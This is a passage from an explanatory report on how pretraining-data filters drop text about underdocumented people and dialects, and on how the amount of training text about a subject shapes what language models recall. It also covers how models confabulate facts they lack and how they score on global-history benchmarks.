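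Builders in 2026 still filter strictly by language. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a corpus that keeps only web pages its software confidently labels English or Chinese, and *CORTEX* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks the language three times. Even multilingual corpora can have little text in some of the languages they cover. The multilingual version of C4 covers 101 languages, but according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), it has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, which tens of millions of people speak.

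### Quality filters

Web pages are full of menus, buttons and advertising, which builders strip out with simple rules. C4's creators deleted every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark, then dropped any page with fewer than five sentences left. These rules work well on menus, but they would also erase a transcribed burial register or passenger list, in which each line is a name, an age and a date. Such a line is the only record of many underdocumented people.

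Such rules are still in use. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes applying them to Turkish web pages, and FineWeb, a widely used open corpus, combines C4's rules with those from DeepMind's Gopher model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that 33.2% of English pages survive FineWeb's whole process, compared with 46.8% for C4's. Language identification and FineWeb's process together leave roughly 8% of the raw crawl.

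A second kind of quality filter is a classifier that learns what good text looks like from examples. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3. They trained it to tell two piles of text apart. One held Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, and the other held random pages from Common Crawl. The classifier gives each word or short phrase x a weight w, adds up the weights for a document, and turns the sum into a probability that the document belongs in the good pile:

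P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ))

where b is a constant. Nothing in this formula measures truth or usefulness, only resemblance.

To see whose writing the classifier rates as high quality, the researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools to census data. School newspapers suit this test because the genre and the writers' ages stay roughly constant while place and wealth vary. Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, as did those from larger schools.

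Each effect was modest, but they add up. Doubling local home values went with one extra percentage point, as did a 14-point rise in the urban share of the population. By the study's estimates, a school would score about seven points lower than another if its county were 50 points more rural, its neighbourhood had half the home values and a graduate share 30 points lower, and it had a quarter as many pupils. The measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a rural school's paper could easily outscore an urban school's.

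Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above those about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored five points lower than those that did not, which suggests that letters, diaries and testimony would also score low. Reliable and unreliable news sites got similar scores. *Anti-AI in the Wild* gives a more recent example of the same weakness. The quality classifier behind DCLM, another open corpus, passed 89.7% of the output of Iocaine, a program that feeds junk text to AI crawlers. Other steps in the pipeline caught this text.

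Some builders measure quality by perplexity. They run a small language model over a document, average the negative natural log of the probability it gives each token, as in pretraining, and raise e to the power of that average. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a corpus that uses this method. Rare surnames, old spellings and misread words from a badly printed penny newspaper all raise perplexity, so a cut-off that removes gibberish may also remove documents that contain them.

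### Word lists and toxicity filters

C4's creators dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, including "sex", that was originally compiled to filter a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and found that the word list had removed about 30 million pages. These were 8% of the pages that had passed the other filters but held 21% of the tokens, so the average removed page was more than three times as long as the average page that stayed. Longer texts have more chances to contain a listed word, so the rule probably affected memoirs, trial records and full-length histories most.

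When the researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers then used a classifier trained on tweets to guess each page's variety of English. The list had removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned.

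The 42% figure is strong evidence of a difference, but a poor estimate of how much of people's ordinary writing the list removed. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check pages from C4 that the same classifier had labelled as African American Language. At every level of classifier confidence, the speakers found features of the language in fewer than half of the pages. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so the figure partly reflects how the list treated spam.

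Filtering by word list can remove historical writing from a corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl from 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. "Slave" and "married to" were among the five most common matches for HateBase, a list of slurs. Historians of slavery have to use the first, and genealogists the second. HateBase flagged less than 1% of mentions, but these are probably concentrated in the kinds of writing that recover forgotten people.

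C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Quality classifiers instead removed a larger share of mentions of men. One trained on Wikipedia removed 15.1% of mentions of Western men and 12.7% of mentions of Western women. The study could count only people who had a Wikipedia page, so it left out nearly everyone who is underdocumented.

### Deduplication and mixing

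Popular texts appear on the web many times over, and builders remove the copies. They usually look for near-copies as well as exact ones. In the method that *MoganBert-TR* describes, software breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences. Two documents' similarity s is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together. Comparing every pair would take too long, so the software computes 14 groups of eight short fingerprints for each document and treats two documents as possible duplicates if any whole group matches. The chance of that is

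1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is about 5% for documents with a similarity of 0.5 and 92% for those at 0.8.

Deduplication software is likely to treat records written from the same template as duplicates. Take two 200-word notices that differ only in a two-word name. Each has 196 five-word sequences, of which the name affects six. Their similarity is 190/202, or 0.94, so the software will almost certainly match them. If it keeps only one, the corpus loses the other person's notice. Even if the notices also differ in a two-word date and a two-word place, the chance of a match is still about 97%. No audit seems to have counted how often this happens, but poor and colonised people appear mostly in administrative records, which are full of templates.

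Builders know that deduplication has drawbacks. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a lighter version, which removes near-copies only within each crawl, because it gave better results on tests of knowledge. *Decouple Searching from Training* acknowledges the argument that removing copies across the whole corpus discards many good documents, but defends the practice on the ground that the corpus is large enough to absorb the loss. That is reasonable for common subjects, but not for a person who appears on only three pages, because the corpus has little else about them to make up for a lost page.

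Finally, builders decide how much of each source to use. Sui and colleagues searched the training corpus of OLMo-2 for little-known Black writers and thinkers. The web text in that corpus is the top 10% of an already filtered crawl, as ranked by a quality classifier, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The model's developers added Wikipedia, academic papers, mathematics and code. For its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes sorting web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, which lets developers set the share of each of the 480 combinations.

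Builders do make exceptions for text they value. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that standard filters would have discarded technical pages, so the developers separated these out early and exempted mathematics from classifier filtering altogether. Builders face no technical barrier to treating parish registers or oral histories the same way. But they protect mathematics because popular tests measure it, and few of those tests measure knowledge of little-known people.

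### Whether newer filters still remove the same people

The C4 audit and the study of GPT-3's filter describe methods from 2019 and 2020. Since then, builders have moved from word lists towards classifiers, and some score each page on several qualities. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* lists factual accuracy, depth and grammatical correctness among its criteria.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the old pattern has weakened in places but persists. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters, most of them newer than C4's list, on web pages in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave the pages in African American Language lower scores. In a search of 12 corpora, they found the variety in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and in 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational.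 These counts rely on the same imperfect classifier trained on tweets, and educational pages would contain little everyday speech under any filter. Still, the effect carries over to projects that reuse the filters. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), for example, kept FineWeb-Edu's filters instead of training a new quality classifier.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters, including C4's word list and the toxicity classifier from Dolma. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. These are shares of flagged sentences, not of everything written about each group. Dolma's classifier did not show the same excess for transgender people or women, so the effect on these groups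 depends partly on which filter a developer chooses.

The researchers also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure comes from only two readers, and the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed. Both studies used filters that anyone can download. Outsiders cannot run the same tests on the filters behind the strongest commercial models, because the companies do not publish them.

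### Wikipedia as the standard of quality

Wikipedia is large, free and carefully edited, which makes it a convenient example of good writing. GPT-3's classifier learned partly from Wikipedia articles. Lucy and colleagues report that the classifier for Meta's first LLaMA model learned from pages that Wikipedia cites.

This choice brings Wikipedia's selection rules into the corpus. Its editors normally accept an article only if reliable, independent sources have covered the subject in some depth, a test they call notability. They must also rely on published sources rather than original research, so an editor who finds a forgotten person in an archive, or hears about one from a grandmother, has to wait until someone publishes the story. The rules keep out hoaxes and self-promotion, and an encyclopedia that anyone can edit would struggle without them, but they also keep out people whom publishers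 ignored. Trouillot's book gives Colonel Sans Souci the kind of source an article needs, while the labourer listed in Sāmoa as "Kuli. No. 323" has only a colonial file.

The articles that do exist are also unbalanced. Gururangan and colleagues note that the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often are seven American presidents, two major figures in Christianity, and Queen Victoria, the only woman.

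A classifier trained on Wikipedia scores a page by how closely its vocabulary resembles Wikipedia's, not by whether its subject has an article there. It therefore passes on Wikipedia's gaps only indirectly, by favoring the subjects Wikipedia covers most. Lucy and colleagues measured the effect by occupation. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, such a classifier retained 35% of the pages from sites whose owners called themselves laureates and 33% of those from sopranos. When they removed only the lowest-scoring tenth, it discarded about 20% of the pages from dental assistants' sites, and a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites discarded 25% of quilters' pages.

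Wikipedia isn't always the worst standard for choosing text. In Deas and colleagues' test, three filters did not mark down African American Language, and two of those were trained on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's effect on a given group has to be measured and can't be inferred from its reputation.

### An illustrative chain from event to corpus

Losses multiply across stages. The table follows two groups of people from the events of their lives to a finished corpus. The numbers, invented for illustration, give the share of what reaches each stage that also gets through it.

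| Stage | Group A | Group B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone records the event | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 to 1 |
| An archive keeps the record | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Someone digitises it | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 to 1 |
| Filters let the text through | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 to 1 |
| **All four stages** | **0.08** | **0.0036** | **22 to 1** |

Of every 10,000 events in each group, the corpus includes 800 from group A and 36 from group B, though no single stage favours group A by more than four to one. An auditor who examined only the filters would find a gap of 1.3 to 1 and might fairly call it small. If the builders made the filters treat both groups alike, the gap in the corpus would still be about 17 to 1.

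## How the amount of text on a subject governs what a model recalls

Recall rises slowly as the amount of text on a subject grows, and a larger model can make up for some of a shortage. If the training text contains 22 times as much about group A as about another group, the model is not 22 times as likely to answer questions about group A correctly.

A rare fact causes only a few adjustments to a model's parameters, and the rest of training can undo them. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that the expected adjustment for a fact over the whole corpus is proportional to how often it occurs. Unusual names are also harder to learn because the software that splits text into tokens gives a common English word its own token but breaks a rare name into fragments, many of which also appear in unrelated words.

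A model also has limited room for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that a model can store two to four bits of factual information per parameter. Someone who knows only that a university was founded after 1500 needs about nine more bits to identify the year, and can't get them by reasoning. Nine bits is very little, but a corpus mentions millions of people and places, and training fills the room with whatever lowers the average loss most.

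A few subjects appear very often in a corpus, while a vast number appear only a few times each. Researchers call these rare subjects the long tail. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted country names in OLMo-2's training text. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times, and even Luxembourg is far from the tail. Sui and colleagues searched the same model's training text for little-known Black writers and thinkers and found fewer than a hundred matches for each.

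### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to relate a model's accuracy on a question to the number of relevant documents in its training data. To count those documents, they ran entity-linking software, which identifies the person, place or thing each name refers to, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence.

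Counts of the documents that mention both names in a question, such as Dante and Florence, are rough. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 trivia questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, 27% had some relevant information, and the rest had none. Still, counting both names together predicted whether a model would answer correctly much better than counting either alone. Among questions whose two names shared fewer than five documents, the number of documents about either name no longer predicted whether the model would be right.

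BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training text contained ten documents relevant to the question, and more than 55% when it contained 10,000. To check whether obscure questions were just harder, the researchers looked at how well people answered a second set of questions with the background text in front of them. People scored highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in the models.

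To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, the web corpus whose filters Dodge and colleagues audited. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts (one to ten, ten to a hundred, and so on), deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of C4, and trained the same kind of model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. It also had 30% fewer training steps, which probably accounts for a little of the drop. On questions with few relevant documents, the two models scored about the same, because a model of that size could seldom answer those even with the documents included.

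Adding more general text would not help much, because different corpora have little text on the same subjects. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora built by separate teams. The rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means identical order.

Larger models did better at every level. On questions with fewer than a hundred relevant documents, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The researchers extended that line and concluded that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people. This extrapolates almost seven powers of ten beyond the data, so the exact figure means little, but later work has confirmed the logarithmic relationship. Li tested models of known size on 1,400 questions in seven bands of obscurity. Across 93 of these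 models, the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models of a given size did no better than older ones, although small models have caught up with much larger predecessors on tests of reasoning.

Li and a few colleagues also asked new models over two years about one obscure subject, Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o recognised the contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from successive years. But Hackergame's organisers publish detailed write-ups online, so far more text is available about it than about most people in an archive. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one genuine work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

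### A formula for recall

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combines model size and amount of text in one equation. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from "education" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". A checking service looked up the 8,913 references it received and scored how well each one's title, authors, year, venue and identifier matched a real work. The researchers multiplied this score by one for relevance to get a quality score between 0 and 1. Because Smith co-founded the checking service, his co-authors tested it against human reviewers. The service agreed with the reviewers on 94.4% of ratings, and every disagreement was over a real work that the service had failed to confirm. The prompt demanded ten references and no commentary, so the models had little chance to indicate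 gaps in their knowledge.

The fitted equation is

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of scholarly works that mention the topic in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and stands in for the amount of training text on that topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to one between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The constants α = 1.48 and β = 0.46 are the weights on model size and text, and γ = −5.19 sets where on the curve a model starts.

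Smith and colleagues fitted these constants to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and text adds another 18%. Much of the remaining 40% reflects differences in training, since models with the same number of parameters differed in quality by as much as 0.23. Quality rose with S, the measure of text, in 37 of the 38 models.

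The 22 to 1 gap between the two invented groups could mean, for example, 100,000 works on group A's topic and 4,500 on group B's. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the equation predicts a quality of 0.46 on A's topic and 0.31 on B's. For one with 405 billion, it predicts 0.72 and 0.59. The larger model would do better on B's topic than the smaller one does on A's, but it would still do worse on B's topic than on A's.

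Smith and colleagues also fitted straight lines, which average the steep middle of the S-shaped curve with its flat ends. In these fits, each tenfold increase in text raises quality by 0.080, so a 22-fold gap (1.35 powers of ten) lowers it by about 0.11. By comparison, making a model in Meta's Llama family ten times larger raises quality by about 0.22. In the middle of the curve, the slope for text is steeper, β/4 or 0.115, and the same gap lowers quality by about 0.16.

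Applying these numbers to historical text is an extrapolation. S counts scholarly works in English, which follow a standard format and may be unusually common in training text. Ten times as many papers on mosquito nets mostly means more different papers to remember, not ten times as many mentions of each one, so repeating a single fact could matter more than β suggests. The formula also uses the logarithm of S, which is undefined at zero, so it does not cover people nobody wrote about.

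The researchers explain the curve in terms of signal and interference. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has independent directions for them, so the representations overlap, and retrieving one concept also picks up traces of others. In a model with N dimensions for storing facts, two random representations typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a hundred times as many dimensions cut the interference tenfold. Concepts that appear more often in the training text leave a stronger signal. The model recalls a concept when its signal is stronger than the interference, so a bigger model can recall concepts with weaker signals.

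This account fits the data, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve. It assumes three relationships, such as how signal grows with frequency, that the researchers could not check separately. They also did not vary the amount of text themselves, as Kandpal and colleagues did, and they could not see what the models had trained on.

Another result suggests that frequency matters within topics as well as between them. The genuine papers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, while those recalled by the 405-billion-parameter version had a median of 806. The larger model recalled less-cited papers, but a paper with 806 citations is still well known by most standards. Even the best model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, remained weak on topics with few works. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has 1.2 million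 works, and 0.43 on rural school dropout, which has 32. The researchers estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Stronger models have come out since, but their developers do not publish their sizes.

### Frequent facts that fade and rare ones that stick

How often a fact appears in the training text does not fully determine whether a model keeps it. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked every mention of seven million subjects in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, then trained 12 small models on the text. They saved the models at frequent intervals so they could compare the passages a model had just seen with the facts it had gained or lost.

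The models learned frequent facts more often, but they also forgot them more often. A model could forget about 5% of the facts that appeared more than a thousand times in a training interval, and it learned about 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. Timing varied by type of fact, with most learning about countries coming later in training than most learning about religions. Whether a model retains the only document about a person may therefore depend partly on where that document falls in the training order.

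The way a text refers to someone may matter too, and historical records often describe people without naming them. For facts that appeared more than ten times, the models answered correctly more often when the passages named both the person and the answer, instead of using "he" or "the city". The researchers saw no such difference for the rarest facts, and they did not change any wording to test whether it caused the difference.

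In these models, the largest of which had one billion parameters, extra size helped mainly with facts that appeared in at least a hundred passages and did little for rarer ones. Much larger models behave differently. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished what a model has stored from what it can produce on request. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. They counted the fact as stored if the model could finish the passage, then asked ordinary questions about the same fact.

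GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it had to answer immediately, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Letting it reason first raised recall by about 20 points for obscure facts and about 11 points for popular ones. So for a strong model, much of what looks like ignorance of rare facts is a failure to recall facts it has stored.

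This finding improves the outlook only for obscure people who have a Wikipedia article, because the test drew every fact from Wikipedia, which corpus builders favor and other websites copy. Someone who appears only in one badly scanned newspaper lacks that advantage, and nobody has run the same test on such people.

### Facts that appear only once

Some errors follow from statistics, however well a model learns. Birthdays have no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) calls these arbitrary facts, and contrasts Einstein's birthday, which appears in many places, with one that appears only in an obituary. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday occurs nowhere else. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing takes the share of items seen exactly once, here 20%, as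 the chance that the next such statement would concern somebody new.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a calibrated model will generate false statements of a given kind at a rate at least about equal to the share of facts of that kind that appear only once in its training data. A model is calibrated if, for example, the statements it rates as 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which errors rose with the share of facts seen once, as the theory predicts.

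The guarantee covers a model that makes statements, but not one that replies "I don't know." *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the theorem guarantees nothing once the corpus grows past a certain size, which depends on how many possible statements the corpus lacks. Turing's estimate concerns what more text of the same kind would contain, and people about whom nobody wrote would not appear in that text either. A low share of one-off facts therefore does not mean that a corpus covers the past well.

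### How common facts crowd out rare ones

A language model can also replace a rare fact with a more common one that resembles it. When asked to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning, Alibaba's Qwen model answered Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effect knowledge overshadowing. They explain that "famous researcher" and "machine learning" occur together in a great deal of text, most of it about a few well-known people. This association outweighs the word "African", so the model answers as though the word were not there.

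To measure how often a model gives a common ending to a rare sequence, researchers trained models from scratch on two sets of artificial token sequences. Sequences in both sets shared most of their tokens, but a few distinguishing tokens decided which of two endings was correct. The researchers made one set between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. They divided the rate at which a model gave the common ending to the rare sequences by the rate at which it completed the common ones correctly. This ratio rose in proportion to the logarithm of the imbalance, so each tenfold increase in imbalance added the same amount. It rose in the same way when the distinguishing part became shorter relative to the shared part. Errors in the corpus could not explain the result, because every sequence in the data was correct.

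By this argument, a model is more likely to misidentify Colonel Sans Souci than an equally obscure man with an unusual name. If a question mentions his rank only in passing, the model could easily answer about Frederick the Great instead.

Zhang and colleagues also found that overshadowing grew with model size, up to 13 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall more, but the two studies measure different things. A larger model could recall more rare facts overall and still rely more on the common pattern when a question closely resembles it. Neither study tests that explanation, and the artificial sequences are very different from historical prose.

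### What a model says when the fact is missing

When a model lacks a fact about a person, it still has statistics about other people. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found this in small models trained on biographies of invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer. The models first learned how common each answer was across the whole population. Their performance then plateaued, and the plateau lasted longer when the biographies covered more people. The models began to link particular answers to particular names only after this plateau, and at the same time they began to give confident answers about people who were not in their training data.

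At the earlier stage, a model's best strategy is to guess from the population. Suppose a corpus gives the birthplaces of some colonels, and 70% of them came from France, 20% from Saint-Domingue and 10% from Africa. If the model assigns those probabilities to every colonel, its average penalty is 0.80. If it treats the three places as equally likely, the penalty is 1.10. But if the model always outputs the most probable answer, it will answer France for every colonel whose birthplace it cannot recall, so France will make up 100% of those guesses but only 70% of the recorded birthplaces. The shares also come only from colonels whose birthplaces somebody wrote down. If clerks recorded the birthplaces of French officers more carefully than those of African-born rebels, the model's guess about an undocumented rebel will follow the pattern of the documented officers.

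The smallest models in the study by Smith and colleagues, which could recall almost nothing, repeated the same names and titles. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters produced 236 references whose first authors shared 62 surnames, and it used "Smith" in all 24 topics. A Llama model with one billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication.

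Larger models make up more varied answers, which depend on the type of answer requested. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Depending on the subject, 40–70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones.

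The effect was strongest for the basketball questions, on which the models knew least. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were typically cities covered in 186 languages, while the true birthplaces were covered in 75, and it kept repeating the same few cities. With films, its wrong answers varied a great deal and were usually less well known than the real directors. A likely reason is that a few big cities account for many birthplaces, whereas no single director accounts for many films. If so, the details that models invent about obscure people would be most alike for facts that vary least in the record, such as birthplaces, occupations and causes of death.

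Chan and colleagues traced the preference for familiar names to the training text. They asked models to choose between two countries, films or people, such as which of two countries was larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever one they had seen more often. At the first checkpoint of the largest OLMo-2 model, which item had appeared more often was the best predictor of the model's answer in 15 of 18 kinds of question, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or lower item. The tendency weakened when the researchers trained small models on text that mentioned each country about equally often. With ordinary text, it faded during training but never went away.

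Fame does not explain every wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test that asked models to choose between two scientists. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions. If a simple preference for fame caused the errors, that share would be higher among the questions the models got wrong, but it was between 44.6% and 57.1%. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that, in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, errors based on strong associations with the subject were common for popular subjects and rare (1%) for the least popular. A model is therefore more likely to confuse someone like Sans Souci with a famous namesake, and more likely to produce a generic biography for a person whose name appears almost nowhere.

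Whether a model invents an answer depends partly on what the question asks for. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked four models about people and things that do not exist. The models usually declined to answer for some kinds of fact and gave plausible answers for others. They invented more when the link between subject and answer was nearly linear, meaning that roughly the same simple calculation on the model's internal representation of any subject yields its answer. That calculation also gives a result for a made-up name. Correlations between linearity and the rate of invention ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, so for some kinds of question a model may invent an answer about an unrecorded person as readily as it recalls one about a recorded person.

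## What tests show about gaps in models' historical knowledge

In 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, correctly answered 95.8% of the high-school world history questions in MMLU, a widely used test. The model scored 46% on a test that researchers wrote from specialist scholarship about past societies. Both tests offered four answers to each question, so random guessing would score about 25%.

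*Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, takes the harder questions from the Seshat Global History Databank, which researchers have been compiling since 2011. Each entry states whether a particular society had a particular feature, such as writing or courts of law, during a given period, and cites at least one scholarly or expert source. The test uses 36,000 entries on more than 600 societies, most of them from between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE.

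For each entry, a model had to choose between "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent". The inferred answers apply when direct evidence is thin and scholars rely on indirect evidence. For example, if no document survives from a kingdom but its neighbours mention its letters, a researcher might record writing as "inferred present". To answer well, a model needs to know both what scholars believe and how good the evidence is.

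Almost half of the entries (47%) are "present", so a model could get 47% of the questions right by always giving that answer. Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on each of the four kinds of entry. A model that always answers "present" scores only 25% on this measure. The seven models they tested scored from 33.6%, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to 46.0%, for GPT-4 Turbo. AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists plain accuracy for the same models, which ranges from 39% to 53%. Two of the seven scored below the 47% they would have got by always answering "present".

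Confusion between evidence and inference does not explain the low scores. When scored only on "present" versus "absent", the models got between 57.6% and 63.2%, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4 Turbo's score was 28% of the way from guessing to perfect with four possible answers, and 20% of the way with two.

Maria del Rio-Chanona, one of the researchers, said in the Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?* that she had expected the models to do much better. But the team did not give the questions to any historians, and a specialist on Rome could well do badly on questions about Hawaii. Experts had reviewed only 14,000 of the 36,000 entries. Research assistants coded the rest under supervision, and the team expects expert review to change fewer than 5% of those.

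### Small differences between regions

In HiST-LLM, models' scores differed modestly between world regions. Europe came sixth of eight, although its greater presence in training text might suggest that models would do far better on it than on Africa.

| Region | Questions | Average of seven models | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 2,178 | 42.1% | 49.2% |
| Central and Southern Asia | 8,140 | 40.7% | 46.7% |
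| Northern America | 1,915 | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 8,525 | 39.5% | 46.1% |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 8,432 | 39.4% | 44.7% |
| Europe | 4,828 | 38.9% | 44.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1,547 | 36.5% | 42.6% |
| Oceania | 1,012 | 35.5% | 38.0% |

The models scored lowest on Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania, but each region's score comes from a few places. The Sub-Saharan African score covers only two areas, the Ghanaian coast and the inland delta of the Niger. GPT-4 Turbo scored 44.4% on the delta but 25.2% on the coast, which is no better than guessing. In Oceania, the seven models averaged 40.3% on Hawaii, above their European average, and 31.1% on the Chuuk Islands in Micronesia.

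The weakness on Africa is clearer in the stronger models. GPT-3.5 did better on Sub-Saharan Africa (37.3%) than on Europe (33.9%). GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.5 points higher than GPT-3.5 on Europe, but only about five points higher on Sub-Saharan Africa and on Oceania.

The gaps are probably modest partly because a model can answer many of these questions without knowing anything about the society concerned. For example, it can work out that a small farming society of 2000 BCE probably had no professional lawyers. This kind of reasoning helps much more with questions about features of societies than it would with questions about named people. Nobody has yet measured how much it contributes to the scores.

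The choice of questions can even lead models to score higher on Africa than on Europe. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 8,640 multiple-choice questions in French from a quiz website. Models from North American developers averaged 61% on questions about Africa and 53% on questions about Europe. Models from European and Asian developers also did worst on Europe. Mosolova and Seddah attribute this partly to what the quiz writers chose to ask. The African questions include Ancient Egypt and famous cities, while the European ones include Belgian beers, French cheeses and long-forgotten comedians. There were 341 questions about Africa and 4,288 about Europe. Another language model assigned each question to a continent, so some labels will be wrong.

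Models and people also found different questions hard. The researchers gave five French speakers the questions from the models' six best and six worst topics. People's scores fell gradually from the beginner questions to the expert ones. On their worst topics, the models scored close to chance even on the beginner questions. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a few hard questions on a subject can't show whether a model has the basics.

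### No single pattern across time

The models tested in HiST-LLM did better on older periods. Their average score fell gradually from 45.0% for 3500 to 3000 BCE to 35.7% for the years after 1500 CE. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% on the period from 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% on the most recent period. The survival of records would suggest the opposite pattern, since far more documents exist from 1700 CE than from 3000 BCE.

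Hauser and colleagues suggest that scholars know relatively little about early societies and that models can handle this limited knowledge, while recent societies are more complicated. This seems plausible, since what archaeologists have concluded about one Neolithic village is often true of others, and a textbook summary could answer questions about dozens of them. But some of the models' advantage on early periods may come from the scoring. The earliest period has only 34 questions, and three of the models scored exactly 33.3% on it, the score a model gets by repeating one answer when only three of the four answers occur. A model can therefore score above 25% there by guessing, and perhaps in other early periods too.

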